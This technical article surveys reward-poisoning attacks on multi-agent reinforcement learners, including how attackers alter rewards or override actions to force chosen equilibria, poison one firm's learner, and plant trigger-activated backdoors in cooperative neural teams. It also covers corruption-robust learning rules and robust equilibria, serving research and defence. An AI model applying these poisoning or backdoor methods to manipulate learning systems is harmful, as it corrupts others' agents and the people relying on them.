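| Volunteer's dilemma, all three volunteer | 60% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Shared pasture, 10 sheep per farmer | 41% | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Rock, paper, scissors, rock against paper | 34% | 60% | 76% | 88% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer changes payoffs only when one prisoner betrays the other, and the average cost per round fell from 0.71 to 0.03 as the runs grew longer. Rock against paper is the boundary case because one player always loses. Its cost fell only from 1.7 to 0.40, and the players took much longer to learn the target. The designer can also make the false payoffs look natural by randomly drawing a win or a loss with the right average. This version also reached 88%, at a cost of 0.41 per round.

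### When a deviation leads to a better state

With several states, a shrinking margin may not be enough. Liu and Lai prove that for some games and targets, no attack that changes only rewards is both successful and efficient if the altered average rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The result holds even for an attacker who knows the whole game. Without this limit, the attacker could always succeed efficiently, for example by setting the reward for every non-target action to −H, but such values would be easy to notice.

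Their example has two agents, two steps and three states. Each agent can cooperate or defect, and the target is for both to defect in every state. If both defect at the first step, each earns 0.2, and they move to a poor state with probability 0.9 or a good state with probability 0.1. If either agent cooperates, these probabilities swap. Defecting together earns each agent 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the good one.

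An agent that follows the target expects 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. If it instead cooperates at the first step and the attacker cuts its reward there to zero, it still expects 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 at the second step. The attacker can't lower the first-step reward any further, so it has to remove the remaining difference of 0.44 by changing rewards that the agents receive while following the target. It has to do this in every episode, so the total change in rewards is proportional to T.

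In the proof, an attacker that changes each second-step target reward by at most 0.1 must raise the first-step reward by at least 0.28 in every episode. Making larger changes at the second step requires less total change. The attacker can lower the target reward in the good state from 0.9 to 0.35, which is just enough to remove the difference. Agents that follow the target visit this state in a tenth of episodes, so the average change is 0.055 per agent and episode, or 1.1 million in total for two agents over 10 million episodes.

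In a one-state game, if the attacker reduces off-target rewards to zero, the target at least ties with every deviation, because no target reward is below zero. An arbitrarily small bonus then breaks any tie. In the three-state game, the deviation still stays ahead by 0.44 after the same change, because it leads to a state where the target's reward is high.

Liu and Lai's result covers attackers whose changes depend only on the current state and actions. An attacker with memory could withhold the second-step reward only if an agent deviates at the first step, and leave rewards on the target path unchanged. But the reward in the good state would depend on how the agents got there. Learners that keep a single estimate for each state might attribute the missing reward to the wrong action, so it is unclear whether this attack would be reliable.

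Fixed reward changes can also fail against a single learner. *SleeperNets* (2024) proves this for attacks that train an agent to take a chosen action whenever a trigger appears, if the attacker always gives the same false reward for that action. In one example, the agent learns a slow route because it collects more of the attacker's bonuses along the way. Making the false reward depend on the state avoids the problem. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies which targets an attacker can achieve against a single learner in linear Markov decision processes.

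### Overriding actions as well as rewards

An attacker who can also override actions doesn't need to account for the states that deviations would lead to. In Liu and Lai's mixed attack, the attacker leaves an agent alone if it chooses its target action. Otherwise, the attacker replaces the agent's action with the target action and sets its reward to 0. The environment therefore always moves as if every agent had chosen its target action, and a deviating agent only loses its reward for that step.

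The mixed attack requires knowledge of the target policy but not of the game. Let g_min be the smallest true average reward that any agent earns under the target. The attack loss is at most nR(T)/g_min. The attack cost is at most twice that, because each deviation adds 1 for changing the action and up to 1 for changing the reward. For (B,B) in the two-action game, g_min is 0.1, so over a million steps the agents make at most 20,000 off-target choices and the attack cost is at most 40,000. The tailored attack has a far lower cost but requires knowledge of the payoffs. The mixed attack cannot make the agents learn (A,B), because player 1 earns 0 whether or not it plays A.

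Overriding actions without changing rewards works if, in every state, some joint action is worse for all agents than the target. When agents deviate from the target, the attacker sometimes substitutes this worse joint action, and does so more often the more agents deviate. Liu and Lai prove that this approach also fails for some games, including a one-state game in which the target is the worst outcome for every agent.

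A black-box attacker first has to find a target policy. For the first τ episodes, it overrides every action to explore the game and gives every agent a reward of 1 regardless of the agent's choice, so the agents learn nothing useful. It keeps optimistic and pessimistic estimates of its own returns and picks the policy with the smallest gap between them. Then it switches to the mixed attack. A longer exploration phase raises the attack cost in proportion to τ but finds a better target, reducing the total loss over K episodes, which is of order K/√τ. Setting τ = K^(2/3) balances the two, so against V-learning, the algorithm by Jin and colleagues, both loss and cost are of order K^(2/3).

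Liu and Lai tested the attacks on V-learning agents over 10 million episodes. In the three-state game with defection as the target policy, the cost and loss of the mixed attack grew more slowly than T, while those of the reward-only and action-only attacks grew in proportion to T. All three attacks worked when the target was instead to cooperate in the first and poor states and defect in the good one. This target satisfies the η-gap condition for η up to 0.1.

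In another test, three robots collected cans over six steps. Each robot had a high or low battery, giving eight states, and searching for cans drained the battery with probability 0.3 by day and 0.7 by night. The attacker wanted either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the other two robots' rewards. The black-box attack did nearly as well as the one that knew the best target from the start, which is better than the theoretical bound guarantees. With τ = K^(2/3), or about 46,000 episodes, and a 5% risk of error, the bound on how much worse the chosen target may be is about 50 per episode, but the attacker can earn at most 6. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of joint actions, so exploration could become impractical with many agents.

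### Steering learners with payments

The same techniques can lead agents to a better equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers a mediator who watches the players and may add to their rewards but never reduce them. The mediator pays a small bonus for playing the target equilibrium and compensates players for the effects of others' deviations, which makes the target action dominant.

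In a game described by a payoff table, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink as T^(−1/4). The total payment is then of order T^(3/4), as in the boundary case and for a similar reason. No player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so the mediator only has to add a bonus that shrinks over time. The total still grows with T, so no fixed budget is enough for every run length. Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider avoids this cost because its players reject dominated actions from the start, whereas the mediator has to keep paying learners while they find out which actions give higher rewards.

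In the two-action game, a mediator could use this method to bring agents back from (B,B) to (A,A). The mediator would add slightly more than 0.1 to the reward of a player who chooses A against B, and add a small bonus at (A,A).

Steering is harder in games where players move in turn and may not see each other's moves. If the mediator sees the players' complete strategies, the T^(−1/4) rate still holds. If it sees only the moves they make, steering is not possible in general under any constant limit on the payment per round, because some of the payments that would make the target dominant would also have to be made when everybody follows the target. Zhang and colleagues show that steering is possible if the largest payment may grow as T^(1/8), but the average payment then shrinks only as T^(−1/8). After a million rounds, ignoring constants, the average payment is about 0.18, compared with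 0.03 at the T^(−1/4) rate.

A mediator that can only make payments may also be unable to steer players to an equilibrium that requires randomising, but it can do so if it recommends actions to them as well. If it also has full knowledge of their strategies, it can compute the best equilibrium while steering towards it, at a rate of T^(−1/6).

### Poisoning a single agent

Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* that steering of this kind reaches only existing equilibria unless the mediator pays an amount proportional to T. They show that an attacker who can both raise and lower rewards can move the equilibrium itself, even with access to only one agent's rewards. Their result covers strongly monotone games, such as competition between firms that each choose how much to produce. These games have continuous actions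 and exactly one Nash equilibrium.

When the victim takes action x, the attacker replaces its reward with the true reward for x + δ, plus a correction that depends on the other agents' actions. This shifts the victim's best response by −δ. The attacker sets the correction so that the false reward equals the true one at this new best response, so once the agents settle there, the attacker no longer needs to change any rewards. The other agents receive true rewards throughout, but they adapt to the victim and also settle on different actions.

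In an example with ten firms, each firm has a unit cost of 1 and the price is 10 − 0.05 × total output. In the true equilibrium, each firm produces 16.4 and earns 13.4. If the attacker shifts one firm's best response down by 5, that firm produces 7.3 and the other nine produce 17.3 each. The victim's true profit falls by more than half, to 6.3, and each competitor's rises to 14.9, which would give a competitor a reason to carry out the attack.

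This attack also requires less total corruption when the agents learn faster. If the agents' average squared distance from equilibrium shrinks as t^(−α), the total corruption is of order T^(1 − 2α/3). The fastest known algorithm for these games has α = 1/4, so the total is of order T^(5/6), or about 100,000 after a million rounds if constants are ignored. With α = 0.05, it is about 630,000. Yao and colleagues also prove that one algorithm can tolerate more corruption if it learns more slowly, so the relationship is not limited to this attack.

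In Yao and colleagues' experiments with 10, 50 and 100 firms, the attack kept the agents away from the true equilibrium in every case. The shift was smaller with more firms, and the attack needed the least total change to rewards against the fastest learners. An attacker that poisons one agent can choose the direction of the shift only roughly, but if it can poison all firms in this production game, it can move the equilibrium in any direction. In either case, the attacker must know the victim's true reward function, though Yao and colleagues hope to relax this requirement by having the attacker learn the function from observation.

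### Neural-network learners

These experiments used small games and learners that store a value for each state or adjust a few parameters. Few published experiments test reward poisoning on neural networks that learn together. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on neural-network learners, discusses the dataset attack by Wu and colleagues under multi-agent reward poisoning, but that attack is a linear program for finite games.

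In the closest experiments, an attacker plants a backdoor in one member of a cooperative team, and that agent behaves normally until a trigger appears. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) lists several such attacks, including One4All, which manipulates a single agent's observations or rewards during training. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the compromised agent receives the true team reward until the trigger appears, and then the attacker reverses the reward and adds a bonus for influencing the other agents' behaviour.

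*BLAST* (2025) shows that corrupting one agent's training can disrupt a whole neural-network team in Pursuit, a simulated task in which agents work together to catch evaders. As training went on, the team's average reward fell in episodes with the trigger and returned to its original level in episodes without it. During the attack period, the reward of every uncompromised agent fell, and the team took longer to catch all the evaders.

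The 2024 attack is weaker evidence about equilibria because the other agents' policies are frozen while the attacker trains the compromised agent. The experiment does not test whether a group of networks that all keep learning would settle on a joint policy chosen by the attacker. The regret bounds do not answer this question either, because they apply only to learners with a proven R(T), and large neural networks usually have no such guarantee.

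Other work on neural networks differs in what the attacker changes or in how many agents learn. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distorts what trained agents observe but doesn't change their rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a transformer to choose good actions despite false rewards, but it has only one learner. The nearest example for teams of language-model agents is *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses harmful rewards to train the communication links between the models but keeps the models fixed.

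## Learning rules that tolerate corrupted rewards during play

An agent can have almost no regret on the rewards it observes and still learn the action an attacker wants it to play. Suppose the rewards in the two-action game are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker's target is (A,B). When player 2 chooses B, player 1's true reward is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. The attacker changes the rewards player 1 observes to slightly more than 0.05 for A and slightly less than 0.05 for B. Player 1 learns to play A, and its regret on the observed rewards stays small. Its regret on the true rewards grows by 0.1 per step and reaches 100,000 after a million steps.

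Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that the two regrets never differ by more than 2C, where C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any action's observed reward. The factor of 2 arises because regret compares the earnings of two strategies, and changing every reward in a round by at most c changes each strategy's earnings by at most c. In the example, the attacker changes rewards by about 0.05 per step, so 2C is about 100,000, which accounts for the whole difference.

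No learning rule can guarantee true regret below C, the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. Suppose a player sees a reward of 0.05 for both of its actions in every round. The true rewards may be 0.1 for the first action and 0 for the second, or the reverse, and either way the attacker has changed them by 0.05. The player behaves identically in both cases, so in at least one of them it earns at least 0.05 per round less than the better action would. Over all rounds, this adds up to a regret of at least C. The best possible guarantee is therefore true regret that grows in proportion to C, with little added.

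### False rewards and broken rules

Tsuchiya and colleagues study repeated games with one state and full-information feedback. In each round, a learning rule suggests a randomised strategy to every player. Each player then sees its utilities, the average reward of each of its actions against the strategies the others use.

An attacker may alter the utilities that player i sees, by a total of C_i. Player i may also depart from the suggested strategy, either because of its own constraints or to raise the other players' regret. Its total departure D_i is the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities, so switching from one action played with certainty to another adds 2.

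When one player departs from the learning rule, the others still see their true utilities but have more trouble predicting them. False utilities do more damage because they can make the wrong action look best.

### Predicting the next round

The learning rule is called optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader. The "leader" is the action that would have earned the most so far. A player that always chose it would be easy to exploit, so the rule adds a regularisation term that spreads probability over several actions. It is optimistic because it counts the latest round twice, in the expectation that the next round will be similar. In zero-sum games, the probability of action a in round t is proportional to

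exp(η_t · [total utility of a so far + utility of a in the last round]),

where η_t is the learning rate.

Regret of order √T is generally the best a player can guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. An opponent that uses the same rule is more predictable, because its strategy changes gradually. If both players of a zero-sum game follow the rule and see true utilities, each player's regret stays below a constant however long they play.

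Earlier versions of the rule achieved this with a fixed learning rate, which is safe only while everyone follows the rule. One of them, from 2015, switches to a slower learning rate once play looks irregular, and from then on it guarantees only √T. Tsuchiya and colleagues instead adjust the rate continuously:

η_t = √( (L/2) / (L + V) ).

L is the larger of 4 and the logarithm of the number of actions, and V is the sum of the squared changes in the player's observed utilities from one round to the next. The rate starts at about 0.71. If an attacker or an erratic opponent makes the utilities change sharply, V grows and the player reacts more cautiously. The player does not need to know C, D or the number of rounds in advance.

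### Why the players cannot move much

The proof starts from a bound on each player's regret with two terms. The positive term grows with the square root of V, and the negative term is proportional to the player's own movement, the sum of the squared changes in its strategy. A player's utilities vary only if its opponent moves or something is corrupted, so V is at most on the order of the opponent's movement plus the corruption.

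In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' true regrets is T times what they could gain by deviating from their average strategies, so it is never negative. In the sum of the two regret bounds, the players' total movement appears under a square root in the positive part and linearly in the negative part. If the players moved a great deal, the negative part would dominate and the sum of the regrets would fall below zero, which is impossible. Total movement is therefore at most of order log m + C + D, which does not depend on T. Here m is the number of actions, and C and D are totals over both players.

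Substituting it back into the bound for player 1 gives, without constants,

true regret ≤ √( (log m + C + D) · log m ) + C₁ + D₁.

The square root never exceeds order √(T log m), so the guarantee holds even if the opponent ignores the rule completely. For moderate departures, it is much stronger than the 2015 guarantee. If the opponent departs from the rule by a total of 100 over a million rounds, the older bound is of order 1,000 and the new one is of order 10, ignoring logarithms.

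### General-sum games

In general-sum games, the sum of external regrets can be negative, so the argument fails. Tsuchiya and colleagues instead use swap regret, which is never negative because replacing every action with itself changes nothing.

To keep swap regret low, each player runs one copy of the learning rule for each of its actions. The copy for action a learns what the player should have done in the rounds when it played a. The player then chooses action probabilities that stay the same when it redistributes each action's probability according to that action's copy. Each copy has its own adaptive learning rate. With a common rate for all copies, the researchers could only bound regret on observed utilities by a quantity proportional to C.

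The table shows how each kind of corruption enters the bounds on player i's regret.

| Source of corruption | Zero-sum, true regret | Zero-sum, observed regret | General-sum, true swap regret | General-sum, observed swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False utilities seen by i | Linear | Square root | Linear | Square root |
| Departures by i | Linear | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Departures by others | Square root | Square root | Square root | Square root |
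| False utilities seen by others | Square root | Square root | Square root | Fourth root |

Some of these rates are the best possible. If one action earns 0 and all others earn 1, a player that departs from the rule to play the bad action for D/2 rounds loses D/2, so a loss linear in its own departures is unavoidable. For observed regret, the proof uses a game in which every true payoff is 0 but the attacker shows unpredictable utilities for the first C/2 rounds. Any learning rule then has regret of order √(C log m). In a third construction, an opponent's departures can force regret of order √D on the suggested strategies of at least one player. The researchers leave a complete set of matching bounds to future work.

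The general-sum guarantee becomes meaningful only after many rounds. Even without corruption, its first term for n players with m actions each is n·m^(5/2)·log T, which the proof multiplies by 512. For two players with ten actions each, this term, averaged over rounds, falls below 1 only after about five million rounds.

### From a corruption level to a distance from equilibrium

The zero-sum guarantee is much stronger in practice. Suppose each player has at most 54 actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and both players follow the rule. An attacker changes each player's observed utilities by a total of C, and by at most 1 in any round. With the constants from the proof, and C above about 130, the two true regrets add up to at most

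4C + 4 + 2√(32(8C + 5)).

Dividing the bound by T gives a limit on the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. The table shows this limit after a million rounds, using the full version of the bound for small C.

| C for each player | Average change per round | Combined gain from deviating, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
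| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.043 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.41 |

At C = 1,000, the linear term contributes 0.004. If two players find an exact equilibrium of a game in which every reward is wrong by 0.001, each can gain at most twice that error by changing strategy, so their combined limit is also 0.004. Learning while the attacker interferes adds only about 0.001.

In general-sum games, the same kind of bound still lets an attacker move agents from one true equilibrium to another. The previous section described agents that have played (A,A) for a million steps and rank actions by total reward. An attacker can lower their observed reward for A by 0.051 per step for about 20,000 steps, until they switch to (B,B). The attacker can then stop, because the true rewards keep the agents at (B,B). The attack changes each agent's observed rewards by about 1,000 in total. The agents' long-run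 play still satisfies the guarantee, because (B,B) is a true equilibrium.

### Convergence of the strategies themselves

The bounds so far concern only the players' average strategies. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, prove that the strategies themselves converge to the set of Nash equilibria if the players' total departure over an infinite run is finite. If the equilibria are isolated points, play converges to one of them.

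The theorem covers games in which some weighted sum of the players' regrets is never negative. These include two-player zero-sum games, networks of such games, and harmonic games, in which whenever one player has a reason to adopt an action, another has a reason to move away from it. After on the order of 1/α² rounds, the strategies in at least one round form an approximate equilibrium, with an error of order α plus the size of that round's departure.

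Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee of convergence to a Nash equilibrium under finite corruption. Average strategies already approach an equilibrium in the zero-sum result above, but here actual play converges too, and in a wider class of games. The theorem covers corrupted strategies but not false rewards. Its requirement that total corruption be finite is also strict, because it excludes departures that add up to √T over T rounds, even though their average approaches zero.

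### When nobody knows the range of the rewards

The learning rule above assumes that all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026) remove this assumption in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*. Their players need no prior information about the size of the payoffs, and multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant leaves every strategy unchanged.

In zero-sum games, the learning rate now depends on how much both players' utilities have varied, and it has no fixed upper limit. For players with up to about 80,000 actions, regret without corruption is at most 80 times the range of the payoffs, however long they play. Corrupted utilities and the opponent's departures still add a square-root term to regret, in addition to the direct linear increase in true regret. Each player has to know how much its opponent's utilities have varied to compute the rate, and an opponent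 could misreport this. The paper gives another version that doesn't need this communication.

The general-sum version lacks the square-root guarantee. It estimates the scale of the game from the largest utility any player has seen so far, and caps every player's learning rate in inverse proportion to it. Since the estimate never falls, one enormous false utility would slow all the players for the rest of the run. Learners that know the payoff range could reject such a value as impossible.

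### Seeing only one's own reward

Full-information feedback is a strong assumption, since real agents usually see only the reward of the action they took. Part of the zero-sum result still holds without it. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses the bandit algorithm Tsallis-INF, whose regret is of order √T even if the opponent behaves arbitrarily. This bound holds regardless of where the rewards come from, so it also applies to observed regret under attack, and true regret is at most 2C higher. With a million rounds, C = 1,000 for each player and constants ignored, the players' possible gains from deviating from their average strategies add up to at most about 0.006, close to the full-information figure.

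Here C must include the changes the attacker would have made to the rewards for actions the player did not take. The η-gap attack therefore has a large C, even when agents rarely deviate and the attack changes few of the rewards they receive.

*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) shows that for a single learner with one clearly best action, Tsallis-INF's regret grows only logarithmically with T, plus a term of order √C. This bound can apply only to regret on the corrupted rewards, because regret on the true rewards must grow in proportion to C in the worst case.

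In games, a learner can also obtain logarithmic regret by accepting a weaker standard. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) compares the player with the single action that has the best worst-case payoff, and proves regret of order log T against any opponent. This standard can be very weak: in matching pennies, every strategy meets it because either action may lose every round.

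Bandit feedback makes it even harder for actual play to converge. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* that average strategies can approach equilibrium at the rate t^(−1/2), while the latest strategies can do no better than t^(−1/3) on average or t^(−1/4) with high probability. After a million rounds, these rates correspond to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03. Their algorithm achieves t^(−1/2) for the latest strategies if the players see each other's actions.

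Players can judge a pair of actions only by trying deviations from it, and these may lead to very bad pairs. In one of Hait and colleagues' examples, players must sometimes play pairs with a Nash gap above 1 to find out whether another pair is almost perfect. These results assume that the rewards are accurate apart from random noise. An attacker might do considerable damage by falsifying only the few rewards that come from such tests.

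### Many states

For a single agent in a Markov decision process, the theory of corruption is well developed. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose true regret over T episodes is of order

√T + C,

where C now covers changes to both rewards and transitions. This matches a known lower bound, apart from factors such as the number of states. If the best policy beats the second best by Δ, the first term improves to 1/Δ whenever that is smaller than √T.

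The agent does not need to know C. It runs several learning algorithms side by side, each designed for a different level of corruption, and picks one in each episode. Algorithms that assume more corruption are safer but learn more slowly. If an algorithm assumes too little corruption, it earns less than its own guarantee allows, and the agent can stop relying on it. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot make this check.

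Earlier algorithms that were not given C had regret bounds such as √T + C². With a million episodes and C = 2,000, that bound exceeds the largest possible regret, while the new bound is about 3,000. This improvement is harder to achieve in problems with too many states to list. When rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, Wei and colleagues achieve √T + C only with an algorithm that is too slow to run in practice. Their efficient version has a bound of √((1 + C)T). For a million episodes and C = 1,000, that is about 32,000, compared with 2,000 for the slow algorithm.

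*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) summarises the known regret rates for K episodes, which again depend on whether regret is true or observed. True regret, measured on the uncorrupted process, is of order √K plus the amount of corruption in rewards and transitions. Observed regret, measured on the corrupted process, keeps the transition term but not the reward term. Arbitrary changes in rewards are nearly harmless to observed regret, but arbitrary changes in transitions can make low regret impossible.

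This is a serious obstacle in Markov games, where each agent experiences changes in the others' policies as changes in the transitions. If an agent applies Wei and colleagues' algorithm and counts the other agents' learning as corruption, the bound can permit regret that grows in proportion to T. For example, C is at least 0.1T if that learning keeps shifting the transitions by 0.1 per episode.

There appears to be no published result for Markov games that bounds the Nash gap or regret of several agents learning during play while an attacker changes their rewards by a total of C. The closest results each lack one part of the problem:

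- Nika and colleagues bound the Nash gap under corrupted rewards, but only for stored data.
- *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) considers one agent that learns online against an arbitrary opponent. In the long run, the agent earns at least the value of the game on average. The guarantee covers a hostile opponent and not a false reward.
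- *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) deals with online learning in cooperative teams under hidden Byzantine attacks. "Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may behave arbitrarily.

### Agents that misreport to each other

Some teams have no central reward signal. Each agent observes only its own reward, but the goal is to maximise the average across the team. The agents estimate how good each joint action is for the team by exchanging estimates with their neighbours in a network and averaging what they receive, a process called consensus. Any agent can corrupt the reward information of all the others by sending false estimates.

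This does more damage if the lying agent keeps lying. Suppose ten agents all exchange estimates with each other, and nine of them estimate the value of an action at 0.2. If the tenth falsely starts at 1 but then averages like the rest, all ten settle on 0.28. If it instead repeats 1 in every exchange, the other nine estimates move a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 each time, reaching 0.92 after 22 exchanges. New rewards pull the estimates back towards the true value, but less strongly as the agents lower their learning rates.

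Resilient consensus methods replace the plain average with a trimmed one. If at most F of an agent's neighbours may lie, the agent discards the F highest and F lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own. This removes any false value above or below all the honest ones, so the honest estimates stay within their initial range. In the example, F = 1 is enough to keep all nine at 0.2. The method needs a dense network because an agent with 2F or fewer neighbours discards every value it receives.

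Trimming works well when all the agents receive noisy versions of the same reward, because honest values then lie close together. It is less suitable when their true rewards differ. Suppose ten agents all report honestly, and one joint action gives a single agent a reward of 1 and the other nine nothing, while another gives every agent 0.08. The first action is better for the team, with an average reward of 0.1. But with F = 1, the other nine agents discard the one high value and estimate the average at 0, so they prefer the second action.

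Trimming also cannot stop an agent from misrepresenting its rewards with values inside the honest range, and an agent may benefit from doing so. Suppose outcome X gives player 1 a reward of 0.4 and player 2 a reward of 0.9, while outcome Y gives them 0.7 and 0.3. A learning rule that maximises the total reward chooses X. If player 1 treats every reward of 0.4 as 0, the apparent totals become 0.9 for X and 1.0 for Y. The rule then chooses Y, and player 1 earns 0.7 instead of 0.4.

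*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) shows that this problem remains even if agents share no estimates. It studies rules under which each player reacts only to its own actions and rewards, and the group still reaches the outcome with the highest total reward. A single player can exploit one such rule by switching to another. The paper proves that no rule of this kind can guarantee the highest total while giving every player a reason to follow it. In the proof, the deviating player follows the rule exactly but first transforms each reward it receives.

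This result also qualifies an argument by Tsuchiya and colleagues. They suggest that their bounds encourage players to follow the learning rule, because a player's regret bound grows linearly with its own departures from the rule but only with the square root of its opponents' departures. However, regret is calculated with the other players' behaviour held fixed, so a player that changes their behaviour may have higher regret and still earn more.

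## Equilibria planned for the worst rewards in a known range

Agents that know how far each reward may be from the truth can plan for that error before they play. In a robust Markov game, each agent has an uncertainty set, a range of reward functions it treats as possible, and it judges every joint policy by the worst reward function in that set. The agents look for an equilibrium under these worst-case values. They don't have to detect an attack or work out which rewards it changed, as long as the true rewards lie within the range.

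### From one-shot games to learning agents

In economics, the older and stricter standard for games with uncertain payoffs is the ex post equilibrium, which must be a Nash equilibrium under every possible payoff function. Many games have none. For example, if a player knows only that one of two actions pays 1 and the other 0, no choice is best in both cases. In 2006, Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed a weaker standard, the robust-optimisation equilibrium, in which each player maximises its worst-case expected payoff given the other players' strategies. The player in this example would choose each action with equal probability, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimisation equilibrium, and every finite game with bounded uncertainty has at least one robust-optimisation equilibrium.

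Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, compare robust equilibria with those of the nominal game, which uses a single best estimate of the payoffs. They prove that a robust equilibrium is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of the nominal game, where ε is the opportunity cost of uncertainty, the extra profit a player could make by reducing its own uncertainty while its opponents' actions stay the same. They also prove that any approximate equilibrium of the nominal game is a robust equilibrium for some uncertainty set, so calling a policy robust means little without specifying the set. Uncertainty can also add equilibria. In one example, two identical firms have a single equilibrium with equal output when payoffs are certain, but several when payoffs are uncertain, some with unequal output.

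Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall extended the idea to Markov games in 2011. In 2020, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, brought it to agents that learn. For a game of H steps, agent i's worst-case value under a joint policy π is

V_h(s) = min over r in U of Σ π_h(a | s) · [ r(a) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) ],

where U is the agent's uncertainty set for that state and step, and the sums run over joint actions a and next states s′. A robust Nash equilibrium is a product policy from which no agent can raise its own worst-case value by deviating alone. The term has another meaning for Lotidis and colleagues, whose robust equilibria remain ordinary equilibria after any small change in payoffs.

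The recursion takes the worst case separately in each state, so it assumes that low rewards in one state never rule out low rewards in another, a condition called rectangularity. An attacker with a limited total budget C violates this condition, because any budget it uses in one state is unavailable in others. Agents that use the recursion against such an attacker therefore plan for more damage than the attacker can do.

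### The worst case as a penalty

In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan and colleagues prove that planning for the worst rewards is the same as subtracting a penalty from the nominal ones. Take a one-step game in which player 1 plays action a with probability x_a and player 2 plays b with probability y_b. Player 1's rewards are r_ab + R_ab, where r is the nominal table and R can be any table of changes in a set 𝓡. Since r does not depend on R, it moves outside the minimum:

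worst-case value = Σ x_a y_b r_ab − σ(x, y), where σ(x, y) = max over R in 𝓡 of ( −Σ x_a y_b R_ab ).

The function σ is the support function of the set, which here equals the largest average loss that any permitted change can cause. A robust equilibrium is therefore the same as an ordinary equilibrium of the game in which each player earns its nominal reward minus σ. Because σ depends on the policy and not on what happens in the game, it is called a regularisation term.

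Suppose every reward can move by up to δ, independently of the others. The worst change lowers all of them by δ, so the penalty σ equals δ whatever the players do. A constant penalty does not change how a player's strategies compare, so the robust equilibria are the same as the ordinary ones.

A ball of rewards is more interesting. For each action b of player 2, list the changes to the rewards of player 1's actions, and let this list have a Euclidean length of at most α. The worst list points in the opposite direction to player 1's policy, with R_ab = −α x_a / ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of Σ x_a². It costs player 1 an average of α‖x‖. This is the same for every b, so

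σ(x, y) = α‖x‖.

The penalty is α for a player that always takes the same action and about 0.71α for one that divides its play equally between two. Randomising helps because the ball doesn't allow the largest possible change to both actions at once. (As printed, the paper's theorem on balls uses a different norm, under which σ would also depend on player 2's policy. The version here follows from the paper's own lemma on norms.)

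In a game with several steps, the planner works backwards from the last step and applies the same penalty in every state. If every reward can move by up to δ, the penalties add up to Hδ over H steps for every policy, so they again leave the equilibria unchanged.

McMahan and colleagues show that many existing regularisers correspond to some robust game. These include entropy regularisation, which encourages agents to keep their policies random. But the range of rewards in the corresponding game changes with the agent's own policy. An attacker's limits need not change with the policy, so the result is weak evidence that regularised agents resist reward poisoning.

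The result also concerns a penalty in the payoffs, not regularisation in the learning rule. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, study follow-the-regularised-leader when random shocks keep disturbing the payoffs and the strategies. They find that, at any noise level, play can settle only at pure Nash equilibria, where no player randomises. Players using this rule under such shocks would therefore not settle at a randomised policy, even when one is the best choice against the worst rewards in a ball.

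### Worst-case payoffs in the two-action game

In the game where (A,A) gives each player a reward of 10 and (B,B) gives each a reward of 1, an attack can make B dominant by changing each reward by at most 0.01. The table shows each player's worst-case payoffs when every reward may move by 0.01. It covers players whose nominal rewards are the true ones and players who have seen only the altered ones.

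| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Range around true rewards | Range around altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 9.99, 9.99 | 9.98, 9.98 |
| A, B | −0.01, 9.98 | −0.01, 9.99 |
| B, A | 9.98, −0.01 | 9.99, −0.01 |
| B, B | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |

If the range is around the true rewards, (A,A) and (B,B) are both robust equilibria. Players at (A,A) can stay there, as they could if they ignored the uncertainty. If the range is around the altered rewards, B is still dominant, so (B,B) is the only robust equilibrium. Planning for the worst does not prevent the fall from 10 to 1, even though the range includes the true rewards. A wider range would not help, because it lowers every entry equally.

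The players could see from the same table that (A,A) guarantees each of them 9.98 and (B,B) only 0.99. But (A,A) is not a robust Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can raise its worst-case payoff by deviating alone. A player at (A,A) can raise its worst-case payoff by 0.01 this way.

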